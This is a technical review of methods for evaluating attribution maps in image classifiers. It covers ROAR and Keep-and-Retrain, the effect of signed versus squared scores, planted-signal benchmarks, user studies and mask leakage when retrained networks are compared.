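The right order of attribution methods on photographs is unknown, so accuracy on photographs cannot show that ROAR ranks them correctly. Hooker and colleagues therefore also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 contain information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

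A smaller example shows how useless features can appear to matter. Suppose the label depends on whether a hidden quantity $z$ is positive, and the data have three features that mix $z$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = z - n, \qquad x_3 = n$$

The feature $x_3$ is noise that contains no information about the label. But a model may compute $x_1 - x_3$, which equals $z$ and gives the right answer every time. Replacing $x_3$ with its average, zero, makes the same model compute $z + n$ and start making mistakes. A model trained without $x_3$ can instead compute $x_1 + x_2 = 2z$, which also gives the right answer every time.

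In this example the original model used $x_3$. A faithful attribution would give it a high score, and ROAR would count that score as an error. The same must be true to some extent in the 16-feature problem, because removing features that a model does not use cannot reduce its accuracy. The toy problem therefore confirms that ROAR can identify which features are informative in the data, but it is weaker evidence that ROAR can identify which features a given model uses. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) raised the same objection.

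### The size of the experiment

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, on three collections of photographs.

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Test images | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals | 1.28 million | 50,000 | 76.68% |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 75,750 | 25,250 | 84.54% |
| Birdsnap | Birds | 47,386 | 2,443 | 66.65% |

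Hooker and colleagues started from three base methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They combined each with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and also tried squaring the base scores without averaging over noisy copies. They count 18 estimators in all. For each estimator, they made ten altered copies of each of the three datasets, five with the top-scored pixels removed and five with only those pixels kept. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 datasets, for a total of about 2,700 training runs, a third of them on ImageNet.

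Unlike region perturbation, remove-and-retrain required training, and computing the maps also took a lot of processing. Integrated gradients took 25 steps along its path, and the averaging methods used 15 noisy copies of each image. Combining them required 375 gradient computations per image, or roughly 500 million for one pass through ImageNet.

The experiment therefore used a very large number of images and training runs but covered a narrow range of methods. The team chose methods that had public code and were easy to run on ResNet-50. LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Grad-CAM were not among them. Reviewers asked for Grad-CAM in particular because it highlights coarse, connected regions, while the gradient highlights scattered specks. They suspected that removing connected regions instead of scattered specks could alone change the score.

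### Worse than random

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. The lower the figure, the better the ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 70.10% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09% |
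| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41% |

All three base methods did worse than random removal, and worse than an edge filter that does not use the network. Chance variation between trainings is unlikely to explain this, since the random figure is accurate to about 0.13 points. The gaps were much wider on Birdsnap, where removing 90% of the pixels at random cut accuracy to 38.12%, while removing the 90% that integrated gradients ranked highest left it at 60.30%, six points below accuracy on intact photographs.

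The base methods did worse than random removal when 30% or more of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every fraction they tried, but at 10%, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy after retraining fell to 58.47% with guided backpropagation and 60.11% with random removal, and a larger drop is better on this test.

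Removing pixels at random reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Photographs are so redundant that a classifier trained on a random tenth of each image's pixels still performs fairly well.

Among the averaging methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin on every dataset, whichever base method they used, and the best combination on Birdsnap cut accuracy to 5.20%. Their scores were nearly identical, as expected from their formulas. Ordinary SmoothGrad needs just as much computation, yet it did worse than random removal and, on ImageNet, worse than the single gradient map it is supposed to improve. Kim had co-authored the SmoothGrad paper, so the team had no obvious reason to want that result.

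### Signed scores and squared scores

The base methods may have done poorly in large part because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels for these methods by signed attribution score. Scores can be negative, and the pixels with the most negative scores came last, so they stayed in the image even after the top 90% were removed. These pixels are often important. Suppose a network recognises a face partly by its dark pupils. Brightening a pupil would lower the face score, so the gradient there is strongly negative, and a signed ranking puts the pupil at the bottom.

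Squaring the scores removes their sign. When the team squared each base method's scores before ranking, without noisy copies or averaging, all three methods did slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points with 90% of the pixels removed. Subtracting that from its figure in the table gives about 62%, just under the 63.5% for random removal. The team concluded that the size of a score may matter far more than its sign.

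The same pattern holds for the averaging methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages signed scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can only produce positive ones. With 90% of the pixels removed, every signed ranking did worse than random on all three datasets, and both unsigned averaging methods did better. Sign doesn't explain the whole difference. Squaring alone lowered the base methods' accuracy from a few points above the random figure to slightly below it, whereas squaring and averaging together lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 34 to 53 points below it. Averaging produces smoother maps that tend to cover whole objects, and later experiments found that part of the advantage comes from the shape of the regions removed.

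Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). Their example is an image labelled "kite". When they removed 90% of its features in order of their signed integrated gradients scores, parts of the object remained because they had negative scores. When they ranked the features by magnitude instead, the retrained network's accuracy was 6% below that for random removal.

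They also prove that a pixel can get a negative score even though it supports the correct class. Classifiers usually convert their raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Take two classes with raw scores of 0, so that each has a probability of 0.5. If a feature adds 1 to the score of the first class and 2 to that of the second, the probability of the first class becomes

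$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

The feature raised the raw score of the first class but nearly halved its probability, so an attribution of the probability gives the feature a negative score. This can't account for the original ROAR results, because Hooker and colleagues explained the raw score, not the probability. Negative scores there must have other causes, such as dark pixels that would lower the class's raw score if they were brighter.

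The effect may also depend on the kind of data. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) tested ROAR on models that predict a number from tabular data, with features ranked by KernelSHAP and by integrated gradients. It included ranking by signed attribution only as a control, which ranking by magnitude should have beaten easily, but the signed ranking did nearly as well.

### Keeping the top pixels

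Keep-and-Retrain reverses the procedure by keeping the top-scored pixels, replacing all the others and training new networks on the resulting images. Higher accuracy therefore indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy differed little between methods. They took this to mean that choosing pixels worth keeping is easier than choosing the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most, and they preferred ROAR because it distinguishes better between methods.

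The strong random baseline explains much of this narrow range. On ImageNet, keeping a random tenth of the pixels already gives 63.6% accuracy, and keeping the whole picture gives 76.7%, so even a perfect ranking can gain only about 13 points. In ROAR, by contrast, accuracy can fall more than 60 points below the random figure.

Yet the two tests together reveal something that neither shows alone. Removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the results of Hooker and colleagues show how well a network can learn from either end of each ranking. For ImageNet they are:

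| Ranking | Only the top 10% kept | Only the bottom 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 70.47% | 70.10% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38% | 10.41% |

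A good ranking should have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second, but no method has both. The signed methods place informative pixels at both ends of the ranking, as expected if strongly positive and strongly negative scores both fall on the object. This is why they do better than random guessing in the first column and worse in the second. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad place almost no informative pixels at the bottom, but their top tenth is no better than a random tenth. This may be because their highest-scoring pixels cluster together, and neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. The edge filter also places informative pixels at both ends, though the effect is weak, so sign may not be the only cause of this pattern.

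Accuracy in Keep-and-Retrain also spanned a wider range on Birdsnap. With a tenth of the pixels kept, networks reached 37.24% accuracy when the pixels were chosen at random, 57.51% when they were chosen by the gradient, and 62.64% when they were chosen by integrated gradients. By this measure, the base methods beat random guessing by at least 20 percentage points.

In the appendix to the longer version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict that Keep-and-Retrain is "a poor discriminator between estimators". They argue that ROAR only seemed to discriminate better because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. The ImageNet results partly support this. After 90% removal, the six signed rankings lie between 65% and 70%, and the six unsigned averages between 10% and 29%, so most of the spread is between the two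 groups. But the unsigned methods still differ by up to 19 points, which sign can't explain.

Cai and colleagues also prefer keeping features to removing them because ROAR rewards a method for finding every feature that is informative about the task, including features the model never learned to use. Keep-and-Retrain requires only that a method's highest-ranked features be useful, which is a fairer demand on a method meant to describe one particular model. They also propose fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one. Their fastest version changes only the final layer and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

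In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), who were not part of the original team, used Keep-and-Retrain to evaluate their own method, which combines many LIME explanations into a single ranking of features for a whole dataset. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, removed the lowest-ranked pixels in steps from 10% to 90%, and retrained five times at each step. With half the pixels removed, accuracy did not fall for the NormLIME and SHAP rankings, but it fell by about a quarter of a percentage point or more for the others. When they removed 60% or more, SHAP and LIME did best. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had clearly done best in ROAR, beat random choice but did worse than SHAP, LIME and NormLIME.

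The test did separate the methods here, but by small amounts on an easy task. Images of digits have wide blank margins, so a network can lose many pixels without becoming less accurate. Ahern and colleagues also applied the test to the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer, where the differences were larger. Removing 90% of those features raised the error by 0.45 points with NormLIME's ranking, about 0.6 with LIME's, and at least 1.25 with every other ranking.

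### How the claim changed

The 2018 abstract states that the tested methods were "less accurate or on par with" a random ranking. In the 2019 abstract, Hooker and colleagues write that "many popular interpretability methods" are no better than random, and that only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are better. The 2019 wording is milder because it no longer suggests that the methods do worse than random. But it seems to cover more methods, although the three base methods were the same.

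The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that squaring the scores was enough to put all three base methods slightly ahead of random. The Keep-and-Retrain figures also show that the base methods find informative pixels, even when the pixels are ranked by signed score. The ROAR results support the more limited claim that deleting the pixels with the highest signed scores is a poor way to destroy the information in a photograph. This still matters to anyone who treats the highest-scoring pixels in a signed heatmap as a complete list of the important ones.

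According to the 2019 NeurIPS acceptance note, the reviewers discussed the paper "extensively and controversially". The note includes a request for a clearer account of what was new and a suggestion to mention recursive feature elimination. That procedure ranks the features again after every round, whereas ROAR computes one ranking and uses it throughout. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if a model ignores some of its inputs and the features are redundant, a random ranking can score better than the best possible one unless the ranking is recomputed each round. Their experiments were too large for recomputing it to be feasible, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks.

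## 2018–2020: The first planted signals in image classifiers

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies used planted signals to test attribution maps for image classifiers. Been Kim, who also co-developed ROAR, worked on all three.

### From the planted signal to the map

A planted-signal test has four steps:

1. Add a feature to the training images, such as a caption, an object or a background, and control how closely it goes with the label.
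2. Train a network on the altered images.
3. Make a reliance check by altering some test images and seeing how the network's answers change.
4. Compute attribution maps and see whether they give the signal a high score.

In these three studies, unlike with the decoy digits of 2017, the maps themselves were on trial.

The reliance check is necessary because a network may not use a planted signal, even a perfectly reliable one, if the rest of the picture is easy to recognise. A single check can also mislead. Suppose a network outputs "cucumber" whenever it detects either a cucumber or the word "cucumber". Its accuracy holds up when experimenters remove the word, which suggests that it doesn't use the word. But accuracy also holds up when they show the word on a blank background, which suggests that it relies on the word alone. Experimenters need both checks to find that the network uses both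 the word and the cucumber.

If the fourth step goes badly, the map may have failed to highlight a caption that the network uses (a missed signal) or highlighted one that the network ignores (a false positive). A false positive might lead a developer to try to repair a fault that doesn't exist. Or the map may be correct and the person looking at it may misread it. A better attribution method could fix missed signals and false positives, but would not necessarily help with misreadings.

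### Captions written into photographs

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. Each caption had a probability $p$, called the noise level, of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". At $p = 0$, every taxi had the caption "cab". At $p = 0.3$, about 30% of the captions were random, and at $p = 1$ all of them were, so they were useless for telling the classes apart. The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

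For the reliance check, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. Accuracy on taxis was high at every noise level, so they concluded that the networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption was always right. Accuracy on cucumbers rose with the noise level, which suggests that networks trained with reliable captions depended on them.

Kim and colleagues are right to call this an "approximated ground truth". High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but it might still use the caption when there is one. The ground truth is more certain at 100% noise, because random captions can't help the network classify the images.

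The experiment was mainly meant to test the group's own method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which scores a whole concept instead of single pixels. A user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, which gives a direction in activation space that represents "more striped". The TCAV score for zebras is the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed the accuracy figures.

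The researchers tested attribution maps by asking 50 online workers to read them. The test included only the networks with 0% and 100% noise, and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker did six tasks about the same network, one for each combination of class and kind of map. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The worker rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, on a ten-point scale, and then how confident they were.

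The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 judgements, six from each of fifty workers, a difference of two points is well within chance. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong one higher. For taxis, they thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with perfect captions, and saw no difference for the network trained with random ones. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever they reached the right answer with one kind of map, they did not with the other, so showing them both would not have helped unless they knew which to believe.

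As with the Grad-CAM survey, the results show how well people could read the maps, not whether the maps were right. A correct map could easily have misled the workers. Suppose the caption covers 5% of the image and accounts for 20% of the total attribution. The rest of the image then matters four times as much as the caption, but the caption's pixels are on average almost five times as bright, so the letters are what a worker notices. The comparison with TCAV was also uneven, because the researchers compared TCAV's scores directly with the accuracy figures but relied on paid workers, who saw the attribution maps only briefly, to interpret them.

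### Objects pasted into scenes

Two years later, Yang and Kim (2019) ran a second study, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, without human participants. They cut objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into scenes from another. They used ten kinds of object, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, bamboo forests and corn fields. Each pairing of object and scene had 1,000 pictures, for 100,000 in all. The objects were between a third and half the size of the scene and sat at random positions. Yang and Kim discarded scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

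Each picture has two labels, and the researchers trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels. Both networks saw the same pictures, but a dog in a bedroom is the answer for one and clutter for the other. Their reliance check tested each network with either part of the picture removed:

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
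| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. Each network does slightly better with only its own part of the picture than with the whole picture, and drops to guessing with only the other part. This rules out a network that accepts either part, which makes the check much stronger than the one in the caption experiment.

Yang and Kim also varied the importance of a signal by degrees. They pasted dogs into every picture of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene network on each version. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests gives the class away, while a dog that appears in every scene is no help at all. They measured accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog:

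| Scene classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes have dogs, and by almost nothing from seven onwards. The paper describes this loss as generally decreasing as dogs become more common, but it looks more like a step. The series therefore separates networks that use the dog from networks that don't, but provides little evidence about finer differences. Even the network for which the dog was a perfect clue still recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without it.

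Yang and Kim compare scores within each method rather than test whether a dog that the network ignores scores near zero. A method that gave every pixel zero would pass that test, and different methods produce scores on different scales. They scale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep only positive attributions, and write $g_c(f,x)$ for the average score in the region $c$ that contains the object. They compute three measures from this average.

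The model contrast score compares two networks on the same pictures. It is the average of

$$g_c(f_1,x) - g_c(f_2,x)$$

where the object matters more to $f_1$ than to $f_2$. A good method should give the dog a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

The input dependence rate is measured on the scene network alone, using two versions of each picture, one with the object and one with the original scene in its place. It is the percentage of pictures in which that region gets a lower score when the object is there. The score should be lower with the object because the object covers pixels that the network could have used. Random regions give about 50%.

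The input independence rate is based on a dog-like pattern $\delta$, found by search, that hardly changes the network's output when added to a picture. In one example, adding the pattern changed the vector of class scores by 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. The rate is the percentage of pictures in which adding the pattern changes the average attribution score of the region where it is placed by less than 10%.

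Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. Its contrast between networks was the highest of any pixel method, just below TCAV's, and its score for the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy in the table above. The plain gradient produced few false positives on the two measures that compare pictures, but it distinguished between networks poorly, and SmoothGrad did better at that. Guided backpropagation changed least as the dog became less important, and it traced the dog's edges throughout. On the last measure, every method except Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the harmless pattern a much higher score than the scene behind it in over 80% of the pictures. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the dog clearly.

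Yang and Kim find this last result alarming, and question the common practice of multiplying attributions by the input. But the result follows partly from what the methods measure. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ and change the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(5, -3)$. The output is 2 both times. The gradient stays at $(1, 1)$, while gradient times input goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(5, -3)$. With negative scores set to zero, the average over the two features rises from 1 to 2.5, which the test counts as a false positive. But the first feature does contribute 5 to the new output, and the second subtracts 3. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the network ignores the added pixels. This defence does not cover guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input and also did badly when the networks differed.

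The sharp outlines of the pasted objects probably affected the results too. A method that traces edges whatever the network does will highlight an object even when the network ignores it. If a test uses only networks that rely on the object, this method will seem to have found the planted signal. Yang and Kim's test can expose the error because its pair of networks includes one that ignores the object.

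The benchmark establishes only that the dog matters more to one network than to another, not what score the dog should have in either. Presumably for this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, lists the benchmark as having no ground truth available.

Yang and Kim present their approach as an alternative to ROAR because it tests attributions on the same network they explain. They also object that deletion tests and ROAR assume a unique set of important features, when several sets may suffice. Their test needs about a dozen trained networks, far fewer than ROAR, however many attribution methods it compares. They argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, such as those on ordinary photographs, but they do not claim that a method that passes will work on real images.

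### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

The third study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), found the most favourable evidence for attribution methods. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested which faults in a classifier an attribution map can reveal. To create one of these faults, a planted background, they cut birds and dogs out of 10,000 photographs, put all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell them apart.

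The reliance check used images of skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. The network gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time, the same as its accuracy with the animals present. The background was therefore enough, and the animals added no measurable accuracy. An image of a dog against the sky would have tested directly whether the network used the dog at all.

They then computed maps for 190 pictures with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two masks that represent the right answer. The plain mask gives full importance to the whole background and none to the animal. No method assigns importance evenly across a background, since some parts of a bamboo forest are more informative than others, so they also made a weighted mask. They ran the same attribution method on the background without the animal and multiplied the plain mask by the result.

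Their measure of agreement is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical images score 1, and a map of random noise scored about 0.000003 against the attribution maps. For eight of the methods, the results were:

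| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Across all 15 methods, similarity with the weighted mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the planted background, and their example pictures show this too. This is evidence against the blanket claim that attribution methods miss planted signals, as is Grad-CAM's tracking of the dog's importance in Yang and Kim's scenes.

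The scores of 0.78 to 0.98 nevertheless overstate the evidence. The weighted mask is built from the method's own output, so a method can score well merely by treating the background the same way with and without an animal in front of it. Guided backpropagation scores 0.82, but its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the upper layers of another network in the same paper, which matches their 2018 result. A method can therefore do well on this test while being insensitive to much of what the network has learned.

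SSIM also gives two maps a higher score for being dark in the same places, since two flat black patches score exactly 1. This probably explains VarGrad's odd pair of results. Squaring makes a few pixels very bright and leaves the rest nearly black, so the map closely resembles a weighted mask that is also nearly black, and looks nothing like a plain mask with a bright background. SmoothGrad-Squared shows the same pattern, although in this paper it squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squares.

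The plain mask gives the more trustworthy comparison because it does not depend on the method being tested. The 13 methods other than VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared score between 0.44 and 0.70. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later gave a rule of thumb that 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

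Another experiment in the 2020 paper suggests caution even with moderate SSIM values. The researchers compared gradient maps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.001. One reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, asked what to conclude from such a case, and another called the use of SSIM ad hoc.

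Attribution maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared each mislabelled picture's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. For every method, the two maps were very similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The success with backgrounds may depend on the fault having a location in the picture, which a wrong label does not have.

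### Correct maps and unreliable decisions

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could act on the maps. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each question, they saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the network for sale. They also chose one of four reasons for their rating or wrote their own.

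This part of the study used a different network, a ResNet-50 that sorted dogs into ten breeds. In the version with planted backgrounds, each breed had its own: beagles stood in a canyon, Chihuahuas in front of a blue sky, Great Pyrenees in snow. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the predictions were presumably right and only the maps could give the fault away. The average ratings were:

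| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants did not firmly reject the network with planted backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients, and some participants recommended it. They contrast this with a network trained on random labels, whose median ratings were 1 or 2. Participants overwhelmingly cited its wrong predictions as the reason for these ratings and paid little attention to the maps.

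The average ratings are more encouraging for two of the methods. The planted backgrounds lowered the rating by 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad maps. For every kind of map, most participants said that it had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, so they noticed something wrong, even if not all of them drew the right conclusion. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. The difference may be chance, but these maps clearly did not help them tell the two networks apart. Yet integrated gradients had agreed best with the plain mask in the experiment on birds and dogs. That experiment used different networks and pictures, so this does not prove that people misread correct maps, but it does show that a good score against a mask does not guarantee a good decision.

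The design may have made the maps seem less useful than they were. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that participants who had used both the predictions and the maps could choose only one as their reason, and that a wrong prediction is the more obvious choice. The reviewer suggested asking only about pictures that the network had classified correctly. Another reviewer asked for more detail on what participants had been told, since someone who knows how the training pictures looked will read a highlighted background differently. The comparison with masks has the same problem, because it requires knowing where the signal is. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues considered users who do not know what to look for.

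A larger study, *HIVE* (2022) by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, supports the concern about misreading. It tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the network's predictions even when they were wrong, and did not enable people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

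## 2021–2022: What retrained models show about the original model

When Hooker and colleagues submitted ROAR to NeurIPS in 2019, one reviewer asked what it measures, since it tests new networks rather than the one that the map explains. The reviewer's example was the decoy digits of 2017, in which the shade of a small grey square in the corner reveals the label. Suppose a network uses only the square, a faithful map highlights only the square, and a second map also highlights the digit. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would rate the faithful map as less accurate than the second.

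Remove-and-retrain should score the faithful map worse than the unfaithful one. If only the square is removed, a new network can learn to read the digit, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. If the digit is removed as well, a new network should have little to learn from, so the unfaithful map gets a better score.

In the published paper, Hooker and colleagues argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy holds, either the map is wrong or the pixels are redundant. They expect to detect redundancy by removing pixels in steps, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the redundant information is removed.

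### A feature with a copy

A small example shows where this argument fails. Suppose four features each take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The label and $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are random noise. The original model uses only $x_1$, so a faithful attribution gives $x_1$ a positive score and the other three features zero, which leaves those three tied. The table shows the accuracy of a new model trained without the highest-ranked features, averaged over all possible orders wherever the order is random.

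| Order of removal | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$, then the noise | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| $x_2, x_1$, then the noise | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| $x_1$, then the others at random (faithful) | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ (also faithful) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All at random | 100% | 92% | 75% |

Removing $x_1$ alone does not reduce accuracy, because the retrained model uses $x_2$ instead. When two features are removed, the rankings with both copies in the top two places score best, even if they put $x_2$ first, although the original model never used $x_2$. If the unused features are ordered randomly, a faithful ranking beats random removal on average, but it does worse than random removal when $x_2$ comes last.

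In the top row, accuracy falls at the second step, when the test removes a feature that the original model ignored. This shows that the two removed features together contained information that the noise lacks, but not that the original model used both. Removing features in steps can reveal that copies exist without identifying which copy the model relied on.

How much this matters in practice depends on how networks treat redundant features. If the original model had used both copies equally, a faithful ranking would put both at the top and get the best score. For models trained to ignore some of their inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking those inputs before retraining so that the new model cannot start using them. They think ordinary deep networks do not need this precaution. Yet the network trained on 5 × 5 colour images, described above, was not trained to ignore any inputs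 and still seemed to rely on the corners, although the top row was just as informative.

ROAR describes the original network only if the retrained networks learn the same features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this assumption the major limitation of ROAR and of their own variant of it. They defend it with evidence that networks of the same design learn similar classifiers each time they are trained. But similarity between networks trained on the same data is weak support, because ROAR removes from the training data the features that the original network supposedly used.

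For linear models, the difference between the two questions has an exact size. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, consider an outcome $y = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ plus noise, where both features have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$. One can replace $x_1$ with its average and keep the model, or replace it and fit a new model. The mean squared error then rises by

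$$\text{same model: } \beta_1^2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{new model: } \beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$$

With $\beta_1 = \sigma = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9, the error rises by 1 without retraining and by 0.19 with retraining. Gao and colleagues call the first figure an overestimate because they want to know how much a variable helps predict the outcome. They add that keeping the original model is better for measuring how much a variable affects that model, which is what an attribution map is supposed to show.

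### What the removed region reveals

Retraining also allows mask leakage. If an experimenter greys out exactly the pixels that form a 3, for instance, a new network can learn to identify the digit from the grey shape.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this effect from the one that ROAR is meant to measure. They use mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed positions) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

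$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The information that the altered images carry about the class limits how accurate a new network can be. When two classes are equally common, a classifier can be perfectly accurate with one bit of this information but can only guess with none. With half a bit, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and about 89% of the time.

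Feature information, the quantity the test should measure, is the information the altered image adds once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels all have one conspicuous colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mitigator is zero and nothing is subtracted from the mask information.

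One example is a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution map marks the object, so ROAR greys out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. If only plain background remains, the feature information is zero, but the position of the mask reveals the class and contributes one bit. Since the grey is visible, the mitigator is zero and the outcome is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. A network retrained on these pictures is right every time, so a correct map gets the worst possible score. If the filling were undetectable against the background, the mitigator would be one bit, the outcome would be zero, and accuracy would fall to chance, as it should for a correct map.

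Leakage has the opposite effect when experimenters keep the top-scored pixels and remove the rest. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that leads experimenters to remove pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. This map explains nothing, but Keep-and-Retrain would give it a perfect score.

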